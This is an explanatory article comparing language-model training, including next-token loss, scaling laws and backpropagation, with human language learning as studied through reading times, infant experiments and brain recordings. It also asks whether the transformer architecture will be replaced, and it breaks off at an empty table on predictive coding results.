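# How language model training compares with human learning, and whether the transformer will be replaced

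## The two questions and the background they need

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most models whose design is public use the same architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Developers train them in broadly the same way, first on an enormous amount of text and then on a much smaller set of examples and rewards.

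People also learn language, but from far less of it than models do, and without anyone using calculus to adjust their brains. The first question is how closely the two kinds of learning resemble each other. The second is whether the transformer will last or is a step toward another design. Critics often argue that the transformer must be a dead end because models do not learn as people do. That follows only if the fault lies in the transformer rather than in how people train it, so it helps to know what the transformer does and what training does.

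### How developers build a language model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instella-MoE, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents its training stage by stage. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. Instella-MoE has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them for any one token. Given a stretch of text, the network combines the tokens with its weights and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

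Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The surprisal of that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average surprisal over a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. One that gave every token in Instella-MoE's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 11.8, in natural logarithms. Liu and colleagues report that their loss fell sharply at first and then slowly to roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 percent for the correct token.

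Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each batch of text, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation makes this calculation practical for billions of weights at once. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update of Instella-MoE used about 17 million tokens, so its 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining come to a little over 400,000 updates. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand, and any that the network learns, it learns because they help lower the loss.

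Pretraining is the longest stage by a wide margin, as the sizes for Instella-MoE show.

| Stage | Material | What training pushes up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science | probability of the next token |
| Mid-training | about 100 billion tokens, with extra science and reasoning | the same |
| Long-context extension | about 214 billion tokens, in stretches of up to 65,536 | the same |
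| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.9 million example conversations | probability of the next token in the example answer |
| Preference optimization | 150,000 pairs of answers | the better answer relative to the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts | answers that pass automatic checks |
| Distillation | the model's own answers | agreement with specialised versions of the model |

The last four rows make up post-training. Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives its objective as the same sum of log-probabilities as in pretraining, but counts only the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes eight answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

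Larger models follow much the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes pretraining on 33 trillion tokens, followed by example-based and reward-based training of separate specialists, which the company then merged into one model. The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit that publishes its models in full. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 47 of the 56 days spent on its 32-billion-weight model went to pretraining and its extensions, and about nine to post-training. The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish such figures, and their proportions may differ.

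### The transformer in outline

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for machine translation. The standard tool at the time for both translation and language modelling was the recurrent network, which goes through a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Each step depends on the one before it, so a recurrent network can't make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer dropped the recurrence. The larger version trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier results on a standard English-to-German test.

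A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (2,048 in Instella-MoE) and processes these lists through two alternating kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each token draws information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. In the next layer, a small network processes each token separately, using the same weights at every position. The original transformer had two halves, one for the source sentence and one for the translation. Most language models keep only the second half, which generates text and lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Instella-MoE repeats the pair of layers 27 times, then converts the result into probabilities. Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts, and much of the search for alternatives starts from that problem.

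### The scaling law

How much does more training buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, and found that one formula described their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. A/N^α is the loss that a perfectly trained transformer with N weights would have above that ideal, because its size is limited. B/D^β is the further loss from training with a finite number of updates on a finite sample. The sum of these last two terms is the reducible loss.

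The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' original paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted them again. They got E = 1.82 (originally 1.69), A = 482 (406), α = 0.35 (0.34), B = 2,085 (411) and β = 0.37 (0.28). Some of the error came from rounding. The rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives about 0.08 for each penalty and a total loss near 1.97. Halving the data penalty would take between six and seven times as much text.

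Training takes roughly 6 × N × D computation, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between weights and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to weights varies with the budget raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per weight as the budget changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for training loss. Developers often use far more tokens per weight to get a small model that takes less computation to run. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, for example, was trained on more than 800 tokens per weight.

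The law has two limitations as a forecast. Its constants are specific to one collection of text, split into tokens in one way, so Instella-MoE's loss of 1.7 can be below a "floor" of 1.82 without contradicting the law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula describes its own data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in computation widens between the models used to fit it and those whose loss it predicts.

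The formula has no term for attention. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same equation to diffusion models, which learn to restore damaged text instead of continuing it, and found similar exponents. These models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. A falling curve of this shape is therefore weak evidence for any particular design, and a better design would change the constants in the formula.

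### Four things that vary separately

The complaint that "transformers only predict the next word" conflates an architecture, the transformer, with an objective, next-word prediction. The architecture determines which numbers the network combines with which. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. The update rule specifies how to change the weights to do that, and the data is what the learner learns from. Researchers have changed each of these while keeping the others fixed or nearly fixed.

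A model can be wired without attention and still learn by next-token prediction. Purely recurrent networks had learned to model language this way for years before the transformer existed. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 with three quarters of its attention layers replaced by recurrent ones, and kept the training recipe and data as close to the original as they could. The hybrid still learned by next-token prediction, and it matched the original's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on 49 percent fewer tokens.

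A transformer also doesn't need next-token prediction at every stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues took their pretrained Olmo 3 and trained it directly by reward on mathematics, code and instruction following, without first training it on worked examples. The resulting model, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, is still a transformer, but its objective in this stage was reward rather than next-token prediction. Because the network had already been trained to predict trillions of tokens, this doesn't show that reward alone could train a language model from random weights.

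Update rules have varied less. Liu and colleagues used a method called AdamW, while DeepSeek-AI mostly used a newer one, Muon. Both methods start with gradients from backpropagation but turn them into steps differently. In the cleanest test of data, from a late stage of Instella-MoE's training, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of one model on 512,000 examples each from the same pool. They chose the examples at random for one copy and according to the model's past errors for the other. The targeted choice raised the average test score by 1.5 points.

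The two questions are separate but connected, because a model's architecture affects how it can be trained. The transformer's suitability for parallel chips is a large part of why anyone can afford to train on trillions of tokens. In a smaller example, Liu and colleagues found that a preference-training recipe that had worked on a network with ordinary layers lowered the accuracy of Instella-MoE, which sends each token to a few of its 64 specialised sub-networks. The recipe worked only after they switched off the mechanism that balances tokens across those sub-networks.

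### What "resemble" can mean

A cash register and a clerk with a pencil can both add up a bill. They solve the same problem, but they follow different procedures and are made of different materials, so whether they work alike has no single answer. The neuroscientist David Marr, who used the cash register as an example, distinguished three levels of analysis for such cases. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which are neurons and synapses in a brain and weights and artificial units in a language model.

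The scheme splits the comparison of learning into three questions. Do people, like models, learn by predicting what comes next? Do they correct themselves by a procedure like gradient descent? Could synapses carry out such a procedure? Someone can consistently answer yes to the first, perhaps to the second and no to the third.

The problem a model learned to solve affects its behaviour. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. How often a number appears in text should not affect a counting procedure. Similarities between model and human behaviour are harder to interpret. GPT-4's probability judgments broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as human judgments do.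 This could mean that the model and humans share a procedure, or only that the model learned from a great deal of text by people who make those errors.

Marr's levels leave out time, so two learners could match on all three at the end after learning in very different ways. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum argues that AI systems can start "very dumb" and become very smart, whereas "humans are intelligent from the start" and build harder skills on simpler ones. His colleague Laura Schulz adds that babies choose what to look at and soon pursue goals of their own. A language model in pretraining, by contrast, gets the text that its developers picked.

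The comparison depends largely on whether evolution counts as part of human training. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, points out in the same article that evolution did a good deal of work before any infant began to learn, and that very little of it concerned language. If evolution counts, a newborn shouldn't be compared with a model that has random weights, which has had no training. Otherwise, the newborn starts with an advantage that comparing learning methods can't explain.

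### Three senses of "transitional"

People who call the transformer transitional may mean different things. The mildest claim is that engineers will keep modifying it, as they have for years. Sebastian Raschka, in a survey of open models last updated in April 2026, compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and remarked on how similar their structure still is. Developers have changed how the network encodes position, how attention heads share stored information and how many sub-networks handle each token. *DeepSeek-V4* goes further, with new forms of attention and new connections between layers, though DeepSeek-AI still calls the architecture a transformer. On a text of a million tokens, the larger of its two models needs a tenth as much memory for earlier tokens as its predecessor did.

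A stronger claim is that another architecture will replace the transformer while the training stays the same. Olmo Hybrid is a large step in that direction. Merrill and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence for hybrids, but they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on whether the gains justify the cost and risk of switching. Such a change would matter a great deal to engineers but rather little to the comparison with human learning, because the objective, the update rule and the data would stay the same.

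Tenenbaum wants to go further and replace both the architecture and the learning method. He describes systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and probabilistic inference, start from basic world models, and learn to predict events instead of words by interacting with the world. The evidence so far is small-scale. An MIT group built a system along these lines that succeeded on 98 percent of a set of tasks modelled on infant development, but Tenenbaum says there is a long way to go.

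No sharp line separates modifying the transformer from replacing it, since a network that keeps a quarter of its attention layers could count as either. "Successor" is a stricter term for a design that displaces the transformer among the most capable models. A 7-billion-weight hybrid that beats its transformer counterpart has not done that.

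## Predicting the next word, in models and in people

Psychologists who study how people read and listen also use surprisal, the negative log-probability that pretraining lowers. They usually measure it in bits, taking logarithms to base 2.

Suppose a model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.5 and "gravel" a probability of 0.001 after the words "I take my coffee with milk and". Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal, so "sugar" has 1 bit and "gravel" has about 10. Instella-MoE's final loss of 1.7 converts to about 2.5 bits per token.

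Researchers can show fairly easily that people find unlikely words harder, but showing that people learn language by predicting it is much more difficult. A listener might only notice that a word is unlikely after hearing it, without having guessed ahead. Even a listener who guesses ahead all the time might have learned the language in some other way.

### Infants and readers

Infants pick up the statistics of speech by eight months. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played babies two minutes of synthesised speech made up of four invented words, such as "bidaku", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. When a word ended, any of the three others could come next, so the probability of the next syllable fell to a third and its surprisal rose from 0 to about 1.6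 bits. The babies later listened longer to strings that straddled a word boundary than to the words, which suggests that they had picked out the words and found the other strings new.

The experiment resembles pretraining in that nobody rewarded or corrected the babies. But listening times measure recognition, and a baby who had only stored the recurring chunks, without predicting anything, would behave the same way.

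For adults, the most precise evidence comes from reading times. Surprisal theory holds that the effort needed to process a word is proportional to its surprisal. In this theory, a reader considers several possible interpretations of a sentence, each with its own probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that each interpretation fixes what all the words will be. When a word w arrives, the reader eliminates every interpretation that has a different word in that place, then divides the probabilities of the remaining ones by their total, P(w), so that they add up to 1 again. This raises the log probability of each remaining interpretation by −log P(w), which is the word's surprisal, so surprisal measures how much the reader had to revise the probabilities.

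On a competing account, readers do part of the work on expected words in advance. The time they save would be proportional to the probability itself, so it would hardly matter whether an unexpected word had a probability of 0.01 or 0.001. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested the two accounts on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. Some readers pressed a key to reveal each word, some read while a device tracked their eyes, and some had to choose which of two words continued the sentence. The researchers used a statistical model that could fit a curve of any shape, and tested it on held-out data. Reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal, and kept rising for words with a probability below about 2 percent, where the competing account predicts it would level off. Wilcox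 and colleagues (2023) found that surprisal predicts reading times across eleven languages, as *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes.

This is good evidence that people's expectations track something close to the probabilities a language model computes. It is weaker evidence that people guess ahead, since all the revising could happen after the word appears. Another result in the same review points more directly to anticipation, because reading times in three of four datasets also depended on entropy, the average surprisal to expect from the next word. Entropy depends only on the earlier text, so these readers were responding to how uncertain the next word was, regardless of which word appeared.

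### Better predictors of text, worse predictors of readers

Among older, smaller language models, those that predicted text better generally also predicted reading times better, as they should if readers and models had the same goal. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for 17 transformers from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. For each model, they predicted these times from basic properties such as word length, then added the model's surprisal and measured the improvement. In every family, the smallest model improved the predictions most, and each larger one improved them less. Shain and colleagues likewise found that GPT-2 Small predicted reading times better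 than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many weights.

The larger the model, the more it underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names, possibly because the training data, a large part of the internet, contains many names that are new to a newspaper reader. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) then varied model size and the amount of training separately. Most of the models predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, which is less than 0.03 percent of Instella-MoE's pretraining. With further training, they got better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times.

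The mismatch therefore has more to do with the quantity of data than with the objective, which was the same throughout. It is a reason not to treat a fully trained model's probabilities as a person's, but it doesn't show that people learn other than by prediction. Surprisal theory has more trouble with sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Readers slow down sharply when they reach a word that doesn't fit the grammar they had assumed. Oh and Schuler cite two studies in which surprisal severely underestimated this slowdown.

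Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that large models seem to match people poorly because researchers have looked only at the models' last layer. A transformer normally converts only that layer's output into probabilities, but researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer and skip the rest. Kuribayashi and colleagues did this with 21 models and 15 sets of human data, and found inner layers of large models that matched people as well as small models do, or better. Which layers matched best depended on the measurement. For one set of stories, surprisal from the earliest fifth of the layers improved predictions of key-press reading times about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When people read the same stories by choosing between two continuations, a slower task, the last fifth did far better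 than the earliest.

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that, in brain recordings, the order of GPT-2 XL's layers corresponds to the order in which activity unfolds in Broca's area, a region involved in language. Recent work summarised in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that earlier layers better match ordinary reading, while later layers better match the difficulty of complicated syntax.

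*The Depth of a Prediction* points out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This favours large models, which have more layers and so more chances of a lucky fit. Even if the result holds up, it supports a shared goal only indirectly, because the layers that best match ordinary reading are not the ones that best predict text.

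### Matching models to brain recordings

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, ran 43 models on sentences and stories that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. For each recording site in the brain's language network, they fitted a regression that predicts activity as a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, and tested it on material not used in the fitting. They divided the score by a ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. GPT-2 XL came close to 100 percent of the ceiling on two datasets and reached 32 percent on the third. The ceilings were low, at correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, so a score of 100 percent means that a model predicts the repeatable part of a very noisy signal.

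Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better (r = 0.44), and no other language task showed this relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. But untrained networks with random weights also scored well above chance, and their scores correlated with those of their trained versions, so at least part of the match does not come from learning to predict.

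*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) tests whether a good match between a language model and the brain shows that they share an objective. Five people each listened to about five hours of stories in a brain scanner. Antonello and Huth measured how well 97 sets of features, taken from language models, translation systems and programs that label grammar, matched the recordings. The match correlated at 0.85 with how well the features predicted the next word. It also correlated at 0.78 with how well they could reproduce the internal features of a system that translates English into German. The correlation with next-word prediction therefore doesn't prove that the brain's goal is to predict words, because the same reasoning would prove that its goal is to translate into German, which none of the listeners spoke fluently.

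Antonello and Huth propose that features which help with one language task help with many. To predict text well, a network needs to represent parts of speech, topics, and which words refer to the same thing. A brain needs much the same information to understand text, however it learned to do so. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) starts from the finding that models trained to fill in masked words also produce brain-like activity. This fits Antonello and Huth's explanation, because those models don't learn by predicting the next word.

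A second test compared layers within GPT-2 Small. The twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched brain activity best. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth did not explain significantly more activity anywhere in the cortex. If some part of the brain held next-word predictions like GPT-2's, the last layer should have explained activity there that the ninth could not.

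One possible reply is that the brain predicts something more abstract than the next word, or further ahead. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) argued for this in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, using scans of 304 people listening to short stories. They found that a language model's features matched the brain better when combined with representations of words still to come. Antonello and Huth accept that abstract prediction is plausible, but ask its supporters what observation would refute it. They also note that information about the future can be useful for modelling a brain that isn't trying to predict. They question whether a match between model and brain shows that the brain is predicting, but say their results are not evidence against predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself.

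### Signals before the word arrives

Brain activity that reflects a word before the person hears it would be more direct evidence. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, first had fifty people go through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words in turn. On average they got 28 percent right, compared with 6 percent for guessing "the" every time. The words people found easy to guess were mostly those to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (r = 0.79).

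Nine people with epilepsy then listened to the podcast, without being told to predict anything, while 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. A regression using a list of numbers that represents each word's meaning predicted this activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, the activity before the word began matched the guess, and the activity afterwards matched the word people heard.

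The difficulty is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock", so a regression given "Holmes" as the coming word can in effect infer "Sherlock" and predict the brain activity that "Sherlock" causes. It would succeed even if the brain were not predicting the next word.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested how much this explanation could account for. They first reproduced the early signal in magnetic recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Then they ran the same analysis on the sound of the audiobook instead of the brain data. A sound recording can't anticipate words, but the analysis could still predict the sound from the word that followed it, and was more accurate when that word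 was easy to guess. The same happened with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Two corrections for the overlap between neighbouring words did not remove the effect.

The match with GPT-2's wrong guesses may have the same cause. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so brain activity that reflects only those words would still resemble the guess more than the unexpected word that followed.

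Azizpour (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If the brain activates a word early, the pattern of brain activity before the word should resemble the pattern after it. The analysis found no stable overlap between the two. Instead, activity continued to reflect earlier words.

Schönmann and colleagues note that these results don't rule out prediction in people. They suggest testing whether brain activity reveals more about the coming word than the sound alone does, which would mean the brain is adding information. Their recordings did not pass that test, though electrodes placed directly on the brain might give a clear enough signal. In a commentary on the study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) adds that this kind of matching is correlational and calls for experiments that can establish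 causes.

### Recordings from children

The brain studies so far provide little evidence about learning, since their participants had known the language for years. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) provides more, because it compares people of different ages. The researchers recorded from 7,427 electrodes in 46 people aged 2 to 46, who were being monitored for epilepsy, while they listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They then used regression to predict activity in each brain area from the words' sounds and grammatical categories. In the superior temporal gyrus, which processes speech, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.053 in children aged two to five, 0.129 in those aged six to eleven, and 0.116 in older participants. Even the youngest children's brains responded to speech sounds in this area, but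 representations of whole words appeared in the higher association areas only in older participants.

Evanson and colleagues found a parallel in language models, which acquired some representations during training that the researchers could otherwise identify only in adult brains. The parallel is interesting because it concerns the course of learning, not just its result. But it does not establish that models and children learn by the same method. Any learner may have to master simple features before complex ones, and the study did not test whether next-word prediction explains the children's development better than other objectives do. The age differences are also statistically fragile. Averaged over the whole brain, the youngest group differed from the two older groups with p-values of 0.039 and 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

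### What people use prediction for

In a 2016 article, the psychologists Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani asked whether prediction is necessary to understand language, and answered "probably not", though they thought it helps. They argued that many experiments encourage prediction by using slow speech or sentences that allow only one ending, and that some people who predict little, such as adults who cannot read, still understand speech well.

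Both sides can cite the 28 percent accuracy that Goldstein and colleagues measured when people guessed the next word. That is far better than chance, but people follow the story even though their best guess is usually wrong. A defender of prediction would answer that a listener, like a model, can spread expectations over many words and benefit without settling on one. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* reviews the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is stronger for unexpected words. It concludes that the N400 does reflect prediction, but that comprehension probably combines prediction with processing after the word arrives.

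Even a listener who predicts constantly has a different aim from that of pretraining. The pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so "the" counts as much as the murderer's name in a detective novel. The loss also depends on exact wording. If a model gives "couch" a probability of 0.9 and "sofa" 0.05, and the text says "sofa", the loss on that word is 4.3 bits. A reader who expected "couch" might slow down a little but would still understand the sentence. Listeners usually need to anticipate what a speaker means or is about to do, and in conversation they also need to judge when to reply.

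Children also differ from models in how they get their data. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) outlines a framework by the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues that attributes children's speed more to how they learn than to how much they hear. A child sees and touches a ball while hearing the word for it. Children crawl towards new toys and point at things that interest them, which changes what adults say next, whereas a model's predictions in pretraining don't affect the text that follows. Children also talk to get things, so a request that brings the wrong toy teaches them about their choice of words. Models learn from the consequences of their output only in post-training, through rewards.

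According to the institute's article, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language. We can't tell from that figure which of the differences matters most. The framework also doesn't rule out prediction as the underlying mechanism, since a child who reaches for a ball may also be predicting how it will feel and learning from the error. A supporter of predictive coding could accept everything on Rowland's list and say that children simply have richer things to predict. One way to test that is to keep next-token prediction as the objective and train a model on the language a child hears.

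## How weights and synapses are changed

Two learners with the same goal can correct their mistakes in different ways. A network with two weights is enough to show how backpropagation works and why neuroscientists doubt that a brain could use it.

### Backpropagation with two weights

The network multiplies its input x by a weight w1 to get a hidden value h, then multiplies h by a second weight w2 to get its output y. Suppose x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, and the correct output is 2.

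In the forward pass, h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1 below the target of 2. The loss in this example is half the squared error, ½(y − 2)², which is 0.5. Language models use surprisal instead, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

The backward pass starts at the output. A small increase in y changes the loss by y − 2 = −1 times that increase. Raising w2 raises y by h = 0.5 times as much, so the gradient on w2 is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Raising w1 affects y in two steps, because it changes h by x = 1 times as much, and the change in h then changes y by w2 = 2 times as much. The gradient on w1 is therefore

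(y − 2) × w2 × x = (1 − 2) × 2 × 1 = −2

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. With a multiplier of 0.1, w1 rises to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

The update to w1 required the value of w2. Similarly, in a deep network, the gradient for an early weight depends on weights in every later layer. Backpropagation saves work by calculating the error signal for each layer once and reusing it for the layer before, so a single backward pass computes the gradients for all the weights.

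### Why a brain can't simply do this

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, state that a real brain cannot implement backpropagation. The best-known obstacle is the weight-transport problem. A computer can look up the weight w2 at any time, but in a brain w2 would be the strength of a synapse on another neuron, and synapses carry signals forwards. Sending the error back would require a separate return connection whose strength continued to match the forward one as learning changed it.

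Timing is another difficulty. The computer finishes the forward pass, stores h = 0.5, and only then runs the backward pass, whereas a brain keeps receiving input while it learns. Bartunov and colleagues know of no evidence that straightforwardly supports such separate phases in the brain.

The hidden neuron would also have to receive the number −2, an error with a sign and size specific to that neuron. This signal would have to change the synapse without disturbing the neuron's ordinary activity, but known feedback connections in the brain affect activity.

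### Rules a brain might be able to use

Feedback alignment removes the need for matching weights. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that errors can still train a deep network after passing backwards through random connections. If the return connection in the example has a fixed strength of 0.7 instead of 2, the signal for w1 becomes −1 × 0.7 × 1 = −0.7. This is weaker than −2 but has the same sign, so w1 still moves in the right direction.

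The random strength could equally have been −0.7. In that case w1 first moves the wrong way, and with small steps the output falls to about −1.5. But once w1 drops below zero, h is negative too, which reverses the gradient on w2 and pushes w2 down. When w2 also becomes negative, its sign matches that of the return connection, and the output climbs to 2. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* notes that in larger networks this alignment can make the updates similar to those of backpropagation after a few passes through the data. Feedback alignment still needs signed errors and a separate channel to carry them.

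Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. The network learns return connections that approximately undo each forward step. In the example, the second layer doubles its input, so the return connection learns to halve its input. A target of 2 for the output becomes a target of 1 for the hidden neuron, whose activity is 0.5 and so needs to rise. This method doesn't need copied weights or a special error channel, but it still needs the separate phases.

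Predictive coding, used as a learning rule, lets neural activity shift to absorb the error before any weight changes. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network minimises an "energy" that adds up the squared mismatches:

E = ½(h − w1·x)² + ½(y − w2·h)²

With y fixed at the correct value of 2, h moves from 0.5 to 0.9, where E is lowest. This leaves a mismatch of 0.4 at the hidden neuron and 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its start and the mismatch at its end, which is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for w1 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for w2. Each product uses only quantities available at its own connection.

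The settling process still depends on w2 in both directions, so predictive coding doesn't fully avoid the weight-transport problem. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) reply that matched connections would stay matched because the rule changes both by the same amount. Gradual decay of synapses could also remove an initial mismatch. Bartunov and colleagues worry that any settling process is probably too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

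Predictive coding produces nearly the same updates as backpropagation if the correct answer only nudges the output. Song and colleagues argue that this is an unnatural way to run predictive coding. They instead fix the output at the correct answer, let the activity settle completely, and only then change the weights. They call this prospective configuration because the network first reaches the activity it should have after learning.

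In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections that lead from sight to sound. Some of these also contribute to the expected smell, so the bear also expects a weaker smell of salmon. In prospective configuration, the activity of the shared neurons drops before the connections change. This drop would make the smell prediction too weak, so the network strengthens the connection to smell to compensate.

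In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks using this rule learned faster than those using backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, and forgot less when training alternated between two tasks. The rule also reproduced the results of an experiment in which people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. When the "blue" push later came with a red background, people changed how they moved on blue trials too, as if the push had reminded them of the blue situation. The same small network trained with backpropagation did not show this effect. This is evidence against backpropagation in a network whose activity can't respond to the push before the weights change, but a recurrent network trained with backpropagation could, in principle, take the push as an input and infer the situation from it.

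Other proposals use the shape of neurons to avoid separate phases. Pyramidal neurons in the cortex receive ordinary input mainly near the cell body and feedback from other areas mainly on distant branches called apical dendrites. A teaching signal that arrives at those branches could guide learning while the cell body continues to process input. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists other ways to keep the two kinds of signal apart, such as weak feedback connections or separate neurons for errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model with error neurons in which learning never has to pause. Adjusting the strength of the feedback shifts that model between backpropagation-like and target-based learning.

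### How well the substitutes scale

Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several kinds of target propagation on image recognition. Many of these methods did well on handwritten digits, but all did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

This might only mean that the test networks lacked other things brains have, such as structure shaped by evolution. Bartunov and colleagues accept this but argue that people learn many complex tasks that evolution did not prepare them for, so the brain probably has a powerful general-purpose learning method. If so, a proposed rule that can't handle hard tasks is a poor candidate for that method.

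Predictive coding has scaled further. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that the standard version did badly in deeper networks, but that modified versions could match backpropagation in a ten-layer network. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, came close to backpropagation on full-size ImageNet, which they believe is a first for predictive coding. The table gives top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 percent.

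| Rule, year of test | Top-5 error on ImageNet | Backpropagation in the same network |
|---|---|---|
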